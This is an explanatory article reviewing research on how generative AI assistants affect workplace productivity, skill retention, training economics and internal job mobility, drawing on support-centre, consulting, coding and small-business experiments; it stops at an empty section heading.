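# Generative AI, Workplace Learning and Movement Between Jobs Inside Firms

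## What do upskilling, lateral mobility and on-demand learning mean?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Examples include chatbots and agents built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Employees took it up quickly. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, cites a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in which 51.8% used generative AI for their job. People now ask it some questions they would once have asked a colleague or waited for a course to cover. They may get the work done without learning anything from the answers.

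Suppose a payroll clerk who has never written a database query needs to know which departments overspent on overtime last quarter. She describes the problem to a chatbot, runs the query it returns, and has a table of the results in ten minutes. Her *assisted performance*, meaning how well she does the task with the AI tool, is now close to an analyst's. Her *retained skill*, meaning how well she does it without the tool, may not have improved. But if she asked what each line of the query did, then changed one, broke the query and fixed it, she might now be able to write the next one alone. The table is the same in both cases, so a manager who sees only the table can't tell whether she learned anything. Merola and colleagues raise the same doubt about experiments on simple writing tasks, where much of the gain in speed may come from people submitting the AI's text almost unchanged.

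*Upskilling* means gaining skills that make a person better at their present job or ready for a harder one. By that standard, the clerk who only pasted has not upskilled, even if her table is good. The case is less clear if she has become good at describing problems to the chatbot and noticing when its answer looks wrong. Those are real skills, but they lose much of their value without the tool, and a test without it would miss most of them.

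Data analysts normally write queries, so the clerk has also made a *task crossover*, which means she did a task from another occupation while keeping her own job. If she later transferred to the analytics team at about the same grade, that would be *lateral mobility*, a move to a different job at about the same level in the same firm. Crossover could lead to a transfer, but her manager may want to keep a payroll clerk who can write queries, or the analytics team may have no vacancy. How far she can cross presumably depends on *knowledge distance*, which is how far a worker's existing expertise lies from what a task requires. She knows what overtime is and which numbers look odd, so writing these queries is much closer to her expertise than drafting a patent application would be.

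The firm could instead have sent her on a two-day database course in March. That would be *scheduled training*, which covers courses, workshops and modules with fixed content and timing. Critics call it "static training". *On-demand AI learning* means asking an AI tool for an explanation, example or feedback when a task calls for it. *AI-supported training* is organised training in which AI gives feedback, provides practice or chooses what to teach, such as a database course whose software marks her practice queries and picks the next exercise. In any organised training, somebody has decided that she should learn databases, whereas on demand she learns because she needs to answer the overtime question, possibly without anyone else in the firm knowing that she learned anything.

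### Why firms pay for training at all

A firm that trains the clerk takes a risk, because she can leave. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker built the standard theory of this problem on a distinction between general and firm-specific skills. *General skills*, such as writing database queries, are also useful to other employers. *Firm-specific skills*, such as knowing which of the firm's four overtime codes the warehouse uses incorrectly, make a worker more productive only at her current firm.

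Becker argues that firms never pay for general training. Suppose the course costs €2,000 and makes the clerk's later work worth €5,000 more. If many firms compete for her, a rival will offer her the full €5,000, and her employer will have to match it and lose the €2,000 it spent on the course. The clerk should pay instead, since she collects the whole gain, and she can do so by accepting lower wages while she learns. Rivals won't bid for specific skills, so the firm can recover what it spends on teaching them and will share the cost with her.

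However, firms often do pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) collected the evidence. American temporary-help agencies taught typing and computer skills free of charge to people who had no obligation to stay with them. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an outside exam, which makes their skills very general, yet a 1991 survey put the average net cost to the employer at roughly DM 18,000 per apprentice per year. That figure depends on how one counts trainers' time and apprentices' output. Under the lowest-cost assumptions, the average firm made a net gain, but firms with more than 500 employees still had a net cost of about DM 7,500.

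Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that wages are *compressed*: training raises a worker's pay by less than it raises her output. Write τ for the amount of training, f(τ) for what the worker then produces, w(τ) for her wage and c(τ) for the cost of the training. The firm's take from employing her is f(τ) − w(τ). In Becker's competitive market w(τ) = f(τ), the take is zero at every level of skill, and the firm has no reason to care how skilled she is. If wages rise more slowly than output, the take grows with training, and a firm that bears the whole cost will train her up to the point where

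c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ),

that is, until the last bit of training costs as much as it adds to the gap. In the clerk's case, if her wage rises by only €2,000 after the course, the firm keeps €3,000 of the extra output and is €1,000 ahead.

The firm gains from training only if the gap between what workers produce and what they are paid widens with skill. If it paid everybody €3,000 less than they produce, trained or untrained, it would make money on each of them. But training the clerk would raise her output and her wage by the same €5,000, so the firm would gain nothing from the course.

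Several ordinary features of labour markets could widen this gap. Changing jobs is slow and difficult, so worker and firm bargain over the value of staying together, and the firm gets a share of any improvement. Minimum wages and unions raise pay at the bottom more than at the top. General and specific skills can also make each other more valuable. Knowing a piece of software is worth more to someone who understands what her division is trying to do, and she loses that extra value if she leaves. Outsiders also know less than the current employer, and may be unable to judge what a worker learned in an internal course or how able she is. *Why Do Firms Train?* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1998) models outsiders' ignorance of ability and finds two possible stable outcomes, one where people quit often and employers have little power over them and train little, and another where quits are low and training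 is high.

In *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, Booth and Zoega agree that wage compression makes firms more willing to pay for general training, but show that firms can have reason to pay without it.

A clerk who learns to write database queries from a chatbot costs her firm little, perhaps a subscription and some lost working time, and she gets no certificate. The theory implies that outside employers won't pay her much for the skill because they can't see it, so her present firm keeps more of the gain. If that is right, firms should be keen on on-demand AI learning, and employees should worry about how to prove they did it. This is only an inference from models that economists built with apprenticeships and company courses in mind.

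How a firm uses skills that outsiders can't see depends partly on its *internal labour market*, the system of entry jobs, promotions and transfers through which it fills posts from within. In a firm that relies heavily on this system, most people join at a few entry points and reach other jobs by moving from a neighbouring one. The firm has watched them work, which is a better guide than an interview, and they already know its products and its own overtime codes. Lateral moves are part of this system. A firm can move a payroll clerk it knows into an analyst's post, but it then has to find a new payroll clerk. The system also depends on a supply of beginners, which is why economists who model AI and career ladders pay so much attention to entry jobs.

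Most learning on those ladders happens without a course. Economists call this *learning by doing*, meaning that output rises because the worker has done the job before. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) illustrates this with data on 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. New staff without an AI assistant resolved about 1.8 customer problems an hour at first and about 2.5 after eight to ten months. That rise in output with time in the job is an *experience curve*. New staff who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in two months. The paper avoids the phrase "learning curve" because the curve alone doesn't show whether workers are learning or following the software's recommendations.

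### How a study can isolate the effect of a tool

Comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't is a poor way to measure the AI's effect, since keen or capable people may adopt it first. A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. If the trial has enough people, average talent, experience and enthusiasm will be about equal in both groups, so a later gap in output that is too big to be luck must come from the tool.

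The software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study ran a small trial of this sort in August 2020, randomly giving the assistant to half of about 50 workers. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared 22 workers who got the tool with all the colleagues who didn't have it yet. The estimates were similar to those from the full study, which is reassuring, although the sample of 22 is small.

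Economists use the term *productivity spillover* for a change in one worker's output that comes from a colleague's training or use of AI. Spillovers can make even a well-run office trial understate the benefit of an AI tool, because the control group also improves if workers with the tool share what they have learned.

Firms seldom decide at random who gets a tool. More often they introduce it to groups at different dates, in a *staggered rollout*, and researchers use those still waiting as the comparison group. In an invented example, support workers who get an assistant in November go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved chats an hour by January. Over the same months, those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2 because they have had more practice. The estimated effect of the tool is the early group's gain of 0.5 minus the waiting group's gain of 0.2, or 0.3 chats an hour. The subtraction works only if both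 groups would have improved at the same pace without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can check whether the groups were improving at the same pace before the rollout, and they can ask why some people got the tool first.

Workers in the support centre got the assistant at different times for mostly practical reasons, which helps in measuring its effect. Each worker needed a three-hour online introduction. Only two employees of the AI supplier could give it, and both had other full-time duties. The software company had also capped the number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that somebody was always there to answer customers. Within an average team, the share of workers with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

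Managers chose when each worker got the assistant, and they might have favoured strong workers or weak ones. With controls only for date and location, the assistant seemed to raise resolved chats per hour by 23.9%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker with their own earlier record and allowed for time in the job, the figure fell to 15.2%. More than a third of the first estimate therefore reflected which workers had the assistant and how long they had been in the job. The researchers also predicted when each person got the assistant from the date it first reached their team and office, which a manager's opinion of one individual is less likely to affect. The estimated gain then rose from 0.30 extra resolved chats an hour to 0.55. If favouritism had inflated the main result, this check would probably have lowered the estimate.

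In most studies using either design, researchers measure output while workers have access to the tool. Even a flawless trial that measures chats per hour therefore shows only how people perform with assistance. To measure retained skill, researchers have to test people without the tool or observe them during an outage.

Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are even weaker evidence. Respondents have to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool, and there is no comparison group to check the guess against. Workers may also not use the time they save to do more work. In the Korean survey, workers who used AI reported saving 3.8% of their working time on average, but according to Merola and colleagues, the time people said they saved had little to do with how much more they said they produced. Part of it went into leisure on the job. Danish workers reported saving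 about 3% of their hours, but the country's administrative records show no detectable effect on earnings or hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The reported savings may still be real, since someone who finishes a report early usually works the same hours for the same salary. Reported time savings therefore can't stand in for output, and they are an even poorer measure of skill.

### From suggested replies to agents

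The assistant in the support centre was modest by present standards. Its developers had adapted an early GPT model using the company's recorded chats, which were labelled by how each conversation turned out and whether a top performer had handled it. During a conversation, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and the worker decided what to send. It made no suggestions when it had too little data on a problem.

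By late 2026 AI agents can carry out long tasks from start to finish. The usual measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a horizon of nine seconds. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure.

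The tasks behind these horizons are mostly software work with clear instructions and checkable answers, whereas payroll work is full of half-stated requests and exceptions that only one person remembers. METR compares its human timings to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can do a professional's working day. Even so, the change is large enough to leave the research badly out of date. One experiment that Merola and colleagues cite found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower, but it tested tools from early 2025. Programmers now also run several agents at once, which makes time per task harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes changes to its own studies of this kind.

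The older studies probably understate how much workers can produce with a current tool. It is harder to guess whether they understate or overstate how much workers learn. The support workers of 2020 had to read a suggested reply before they could use it, so they saw a good deal of how their best colleagues handled customers. An agent in 2026 can give the payroll clerk a finished overtime report without showing her the query behind it, but it can also explain every line of that query as often as she asks.

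## Who gains more from an AI assistant, beginners or experienced staff?

In the support centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, beginners gained a great deal from the assistant and the best workers gained nothing. Across all workers, the number of chats resolved per hour rose by an average of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%. Most of the gain came from speed. Chats that had taken a little over 40 minutes became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at the same time. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

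The researchers ranked workers against others at the same employer on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. The lowest fifth went on to resolve 0.5 more chats an hour, a gain of 36%, while the top fifth resolved no more than before. Newer workers also gained more. Those who got the assistant in their first month resolved 0.7 more chats an hour, while those with over a year's experience showed no gain. Skill and experience each mattered when the researchers held the other constant, so a weak worker gained more than a strong one who had been there just as long.

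Some of the 36% gain among the weakest workers could be luck evening out. A worker who landed in the bottom fifth after a few bad months would probably have improved anyway, and one who reached the top after a few good months would probably have slipped. But the researchers found that the top third's output kept rising after they got the assistant, as did everyone else's, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

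Quality fell slightly among the best workers, who solved a smaller share of problems and had less satisfied customers. Both declines were statistically significant. The likely reason is that the assistant had learned from top performers' chats, so it passed their way of working on to everyone else but offered them only a version of what they already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The second explanation fits the fact that strong workers, like weak ones, followed more of the assistant's suggestions as the months passed, even though they had little to gain. If they stop writing original replies, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

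There is some direct evidence that the assistant spread good practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar the messages of top and bottom workers were, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.55 among workers without the assistant and 0.61 among those with it, mostly because the weaker workers changed how they wrote. Customers may also have been asking different questions by then, so the researchers call this result only suggestive.

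The assistant shortened chats about the most common problems, payroll and account access, by about 10%. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14% and the rarest by 11%, perhaps because it had too few examples of them to learn from. With the overall frequency of a problem held constant, the assistant saved 15% of the time on problems a worker had met least often and 10% on those they had met most. A worker who has reset a thousand passwords may still be a beginner at setting up a wage deduction for child support, and so benefit from the assistant as a beginner would.

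New staff with the assistant reach in two months the output that staff without it reach in eight to ten, and after five months they pass 3 resolved chats an hour. The assistant does not account for the whole gap, because workers who never got it already resolved fewer chats on average than those who later did (1.7 an hour against 2.0 before anyone had it). A group who got the assistant in their fifth month gives a better comparison, because the same people appear with and without it. For four months they improved as slowly as the workers who never had it, and then their output began to rise as fast as that of new staff who had started with it.

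### What workers could do when the assistant failed

The steeper curve could still come entirely from the tool, in which case workers should fall back to their old speed, or below it, as soon as the tool stopped working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check this because the tool sometimes did stop. On the morning of 10 September 2020, an engineer at the AI supplier crashed the system by running a load test, which simulates heavy traffic. Almost 100% of chats that morning got no suggestions, compared with 30% to 40% on an ordinary day.

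The supplier recorded its larger outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. The researchers compared chats from those periods with the same workers' chats from before they had the assistant, adjusting for the month and each worker's time in the job. They measured chat length because they didn't know whether each chat had solved the customer's problem.

While the assistant was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter almost immediately and stayed that way. During outages, workers who had used the assistant for a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. Workers followed 38% of its suggestions on average. The third who followed the most in their first month became much quicker and kept the improvement during outages, while the third who followed the fewest showed no improvement during outages, even after long access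 to the assistant.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect if workers were learning. Learning takes time, and it happens to people who try the suggestions and see how customers react. If the tool only did the work for them, it would have a large effect immediately and none when it was off.

During outages, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before workers had the assistant, so workers seem to have been faster without it than with it. Learning can't explain all of that. Outages are rare and don't strike at random, and the chats during them may have been easier. The estimates are also noisy. A shorter chat might be a worse one, and workers who chose to follow the suggestions may already have been keener to learn. Even taken at face value, the test shows only that people could manage without the tool for an afternoon, not whether they would keep the skill after six months without it. The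 researchers split the main outage results by how closely workers followed suggestions, not by experience, so the results don't show whether beginners retained more than veterans.

Some workers in this centre seem to have gained skills that they retained, though it is unknown how much. The centre also suited learning unusually well, because the product changed slowly, the questions recurred, and workers saw within minutes whether a reply had helped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that in a faster-changing field, workers might learn outdated practices from the same kind of tool.

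### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

People can learn the support centre job in under a year. Management consultants are a harder case, because even the weakest have passed a severe selection. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each did a first task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

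About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 was good at this. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster. Graders who didn't know who had used AI gave the group without it an average of 4.4 out of 10. The average was 1.3 points higher for consultants with GPT-4 alone and 1.5 points higher for those with both GPT-4 and the instructions.

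Consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by about 43% with AI, compared with 17% for the upper half, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). These figures may overstate how much AI helped the lower half, because they compare each half's score with AI to its own earlier score without it, and people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help. But the upper half also gained, unlike the best support workers, because GPT-4 had not been trained on these consultants' own work and could add to what they already knew.

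The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose the right brand. That fell to 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the prompting instructions. The difference between the last two groups is only weakly significant, but it suggests that a short lesson on prompting may not prevent such mistakes.

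Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a *jagged frontier*. Two tasks can look equally hard to a person, yet AI may do one well and the other badly. The mistakes were also hard to see. Graders who had not been told the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged a junior consultant by how well she argued her case would have been more impressed by her work with AI, although it gave good advice less often.

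Consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand, averaged over all three groups, but the quality of their work on the shoe task was not detectably different. So experience helped with the task that demanded judgement. The published estimates don't show whether GPT-4 misled the newer consultants more often than the others, and nearly everyone in the experiment was early in their career. A current model might well read the interview notes properly, but it will get other tasks wrong, and people will still have trouble guessing which.

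### Less schooling, or less skill with AI

Even the weaker workers in a firm resemble their colleagues, because the same employer hired them all. To compare people who differed more, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina and divided them by education. One group had completed less than half of a post-secondary degree, or none, and the other had completed more than half. Few were new to work. The less educated group averaged about ten years' experience, and the more educated group between eleven and twelve.

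Participants read an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food-delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to find the cause of a business problem in a short report and propose a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant built on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn a supermarket gift card worth up to about $18 for good answers.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) higher. If scores followed a bell curve, that lead would put the average member of the group ahead of about 71% of the less educated group. With the assistant, the less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group gained 0.834, which cut the gap by three-quarters, to 0.139. On average, less educated people with AI scored well above more educated people without it.

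Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked all participants about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar participants who had not. For the more educated group, the difference was 0.071, which could be due to chance. Cruces and colleagues take these results as a sign that the assistant helped people understand the problem as well as write about it. That is plausible, but the test was undemanding, since the questions came minutes later and concerned the same café or shop. All of the improvement was in explaining the cause of the problem, and previous use of AI made no difference on multiple-choice questions about the report's figure and facts. Asking participants to diagnose a new business without AI would have been a better test of retained skill.

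The chat records help explain the narrower gap. People in both groups sent about three messages each, and about two-thirds of each group asked the assistant to draft the reply. In 64% of cases the final answer contained a complete copy of the AI's text. If most people submit text from the same source, their scores are bound to be closer together. More educated participants gave the assistant more specific instructions, though. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to paste its answer whole, and they more often mixed its text with their own.

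That raises the possibility that skill in using AI will matter more than older advantages. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students had three days to learn how large language models work, studying at least three hours a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, articles and classmates, but no AI model. All of them then sat an exam with one page of notes, so the experiment measured what they had learned and could still use.

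The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%. The benefit was larger for people with more of what Anand and Idan call *AI interaction competence*, the ability to write a precise request, check the answer and improve on it. Novices with a lot of this skill benefited most, while those with little gained much less. Neither better grades nor more knowledge of the subject predicted a larger benefit.

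The finding would be striking if it held up, but the study has several weaknesses. With fewer than 200 participants, it could easily have missed a real effect of grades or previous knowledge. The paper is also unclear about how it measured the crucial skill. Its list of survey questions includes participants' own ratings of the skill, but the results section describes the skill as inferred from behaviour. Finally, 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT before the exam, compared with 9 in the group with it. The true benefit of ChatGPT is larger than it seems if those who left were struggling, but smaller if they were able students.

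Anand and Idan also tried to help novices who studied with ChatGPT. One group received a map of the main concepts and the order in which to learn them. They scored 45% on average, against 38% for novices without the map, and their scores varied less. The map seemed to help most the novices who were least skilled with AI. Both results are statistically weak, but they make sense, since a person who doesn't know what a subject contains can't ask good questions about it. Another group had to study for four hours a day instead of three and scored 37%, so the extra time with the chatbot didn't help.

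### Where stronger performers gained more

In all of these experiments, weaker performers gained on average when the AI was good at the task. A field experiment in Kenya found the opposite. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. The owners ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. The other half received written business guides from the International Labour Organization, so the experiment compares AI advice with fixed training material rather than with no help.

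The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit over about two and a half months. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The evidence for a difference between the two groups, almost a quarter of a standard deviation, is stronger than the evidence for the strong performers' gain alone.

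Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. These can cost money without fixing the real problem. Successful owners tended to choose advice that suited their business. They presumably knew more about why customers came to them, and the assistant couldn't supply that knowledge.

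The Kenyan result may exaggerate the danger to beginners in a firm, because a shop owner has no manager to notice if she sets her prices too low. On the other hand, revenue and profit are a tougher measure than a grader's opinion. The consultants' shoe plans scored well with graders but were not tested by actual sales.

Evidence on software developers is mixed. In the largest trials, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, Cui and co-authors found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers (as summarised by Cruces and colleagues). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a one-person software team, describes the same gain as concentrated among juniors, with little or none for seniors who already knew the code. The experienced open-source programmers who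 were 19% slower with AI also fit this pattern, since they were working on their own projects. They believed that the tools had made them faster.

But Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found that less experienced programmers used AI more, and the later version of their study found the productivity gains mostly among experienced ones. Cruces and colleagues report that that version covered more than 160,000 developers and found little evidence of any benefit early in a career. The study followed people who chose when to use AI, rather than assigning it at random, so someone might have used it more in a month when she was programming more anyway. The difference in setting might also explain part of the conflict. A junior developer at Microsoft gets a defined task and a colleague who reviews her code, while one working alone on a public project has to decide what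 is worth building and whether the AI's version is any good.

These studies are mostly about tools that complete a line of code or answer a question. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that none of the productivity research it reviews tested agents. Results from 2026 begin to fill this gap, though so far they show more about who uses agents than about who gains from them. When Microsoft introduced coding agents in early 2026, junior engineers were less likely than mid-level ones to try GitHub's Copilot CLI, and senior engineers were more likely to, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). With the earlier tools in Daniotti and colleagues' data, less experienced people used AI more.

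One of the Microsoft developers explained this by saying that experienced people can divide a job into pieces, hand these to the agent and review the results, whereas juniors "don't know what they don't know". That is one person's opinion, and seniors may simply have more freedom to experiment, but it fits how agents change the work. A programmer using autocomplete still writes the program and can judge each suggestion as it arrives, while using an agent is closer to managing, which few people do well in their first year. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of newcomers to software work, notes that deadlines in some teams already assume that everyone uses AI, which can push beginners to adopt it before they can judge its output.

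### What narrows the gap and what widens it

The results conflict less than they seem to. Think of an assistant as a source of suggestions, of which a share *p* are good. Acting on a good suggestion gains the worker an amount *G*, and acting on a bad one loses *L*. If she acts on a share *g* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, her average gain per suggestion is

p·g·G − (1 − p)·b·L.

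Whether beginners or experienced staff gain more from an AI assistant can depend on how often its suggestions are good. In a hypothetical example, a beginner can't tell good suggestions from bad and acts on 90% of both. An experienced colleague also acts on 90% of the good ones but on only 20% of the bad. Acting on a good suggestion is worth €10 to the beginner but €5 to her colleague, because he would have thought of half of it himself. Acting on a bad one costs either of them €10. When 95% of the suggestions are good, the beginner gains €8.10 per suggestion and her colleague about €4.20, so the gap between them narrows. When only 40% are good, she loses €1.80 per suggestion and he gains €0.60.

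The support centre resembles the first case. Its assistant had learned from the best workers in the same job, so its suggestions were valuable to beginners but nearly useless to those workers. It also made no suggestion when it had too little data, which must have kept many bad suggestions away from workers who couldn't have spotted them. The Kenyan assistant had no such advantage. It could give advice that was sensible in general but wrong for a particular shop, and the owners who most needed help were the least able to recognise such advice.

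Who gains more depends on both the task and the user. The model makes more bad suggestions when a task is beyond its ability, and how many of them do harm depends on how well the user can check them. If nearly everything the model produces is right, a beginner can copy it and do well, at least while she has the tool. Being able to check the output matters more when the model is often wrong, especially if its errors are persuasive. The consultants had plenty of general ability but still accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4, because nothing in its prose revealed the mistake. They would have had to go back to the interviews to catch it.

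A firm can influence these conditions by building an assistant on its own best work, having the tool decline questions outside its range, and giving beginners something to check answers against, such as a list of known cases or a colleague who reads the result. The concept map in Anand and Idan's experiment is a modest example. Quick feedback probably helps too. A support worker who sends a bad reply hears from the customer within a minute, while a shop owner who makes a bad price cut may not see the harm for months, and may then attribute it to something else, such as the weather.

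Better models should make good suggestions more common, which by itself favours beginners. But firms also give better models longer and harder jobs, and a mistake in finished work can do more harm than a mistake in a suggested sentence. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for current agents. Cruces and colleagues point to a 2026 economic model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can rise at one stage of AI progress and fall at another, depending partly on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the next.

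Narrowing the performance gap on one task doesn't necessarily narrow the gap at work. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments usually give juniors and seniors the same task, which firms seldom do. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner advises clients and plans strategy. An assistant that brings the associate's memos up to a third-year's standard narrows the gap in memo-writing, but it may also give the partner less reason to hire someone to write memos.

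## When does working with AI stop people from learning the work?

A law firm has first-year associates draft memos because it needs the memos, but drafting is also how associates learn the law. If an AI assistant writes the memos, the firm still gets them, but the associates may learn very little. How much they learn depends on which part of the work the assistant takes over.

Suppose the payroll clerk writes her overtime query without help. She has to recall how to select one department's records, which makes it easier to recall next time. Her first version counts some overtime twice. She realises from the error that she has misunderstood how two tables fit together, so she looks for the cause, tries a fix and sees at once whether it worked. By lunchtime she has a working query and some sense of how such queries go wrong. If a chatbot gives her the finished query at nine o'clock, she saves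 the morning but gets no practice in recalling the method or in finding and fixing mistakes.

Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is what a person can still do after time has passed and conditions have changed. Some obstacles, called *desirable difficulties*, make practice slower and more annoying but make the learning last longer. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this idea to AI, arguing that if effort is part of how skill forms, an assistant that removes the effort by default will also remove some of the learning. But the theory doesn't predict that AI always harms learning, because a difficulty helps only someone who can get past it. A clerk who stares for an hour at an error message she doesn't understand learns almost nothing, and a chatbot's explanation would teach her more.

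### A trial with 52 programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a tool they had never used, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) called Trio. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow. The programmers all used Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

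Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

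The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, meaning percentage points, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations, so the average programmer without AI probably did better than about 77% of those with it. People with AI finished in 23 minutes and those without it in 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Although the group without AI scored higher on the quiz, four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI completed both.

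The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing mistakes in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the exercises, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Many of these errors were typing mistakes, but some came from misunderstanding Trio. For instance, a programmer who forgets to write "await" before a function that has to wait gets a warning, and has to work out what "await" does to fix it. People without AI met far more errors of this kind, and the quiz tested the same ideas. Firms need people with debugging skills to find the mistakes in AI-written code.

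The sample was only 52 people, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so AI may have harmed learning a little or a lot. A pilot with 20 people also found lower scores with AI, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

The quiz came straight after the exercises, so we don't know how much either group remembered a month later. Such gaps can last, though. In an experiment by Barcaui, cited by Fan, undergraduates who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio, because they were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could. Someone who had to maintain the code the next month might have asked more questions, although managers with deadlines also tell people to hurry.

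Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, wonders why the trial used GPT-4o when much better models existed. The choice hardly matters for people who had the AI do the two exercises, because GPT-4o could already do both. A newer model might have explained Trio better to those who asked. But Shen and Tamkin, who did not test coding agents, expect them to harm learning more than a chat window does, because a person using an agent has even less to do.

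### Six ways of using the same assistant

Individual results in the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the group's members at work and sorted the participants by how they used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took generated code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
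| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked the AI for explanations or concepts averaged about 69% on the quiz, as high as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Spending longer on the task did not guarantee learning. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, and programmers who copied out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better.

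These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Perhaps those who asked good questions were more curious or able and would have done well anyway. The trial is good evidence that access to AI lowered scores on average, but it doesn't show whether asking the assistant for explanations would help someone inclined to paste in its answers.

Junior developers seem aware of the problem. *Verification-Conditioned Use* reports interviews with 13 Brazilian interns and junior developers, who mostly used AI when they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." Her rule protects the quality of her work, but newcomers will find it hard to follow because they can check so little yet. The interviewees also thought that employers increasingly want people who can judge an AI's output, but they described their own learning with AI as shallow,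 which makes that judgement harder to acquire.

### Can more tasks make up for learning less from each?

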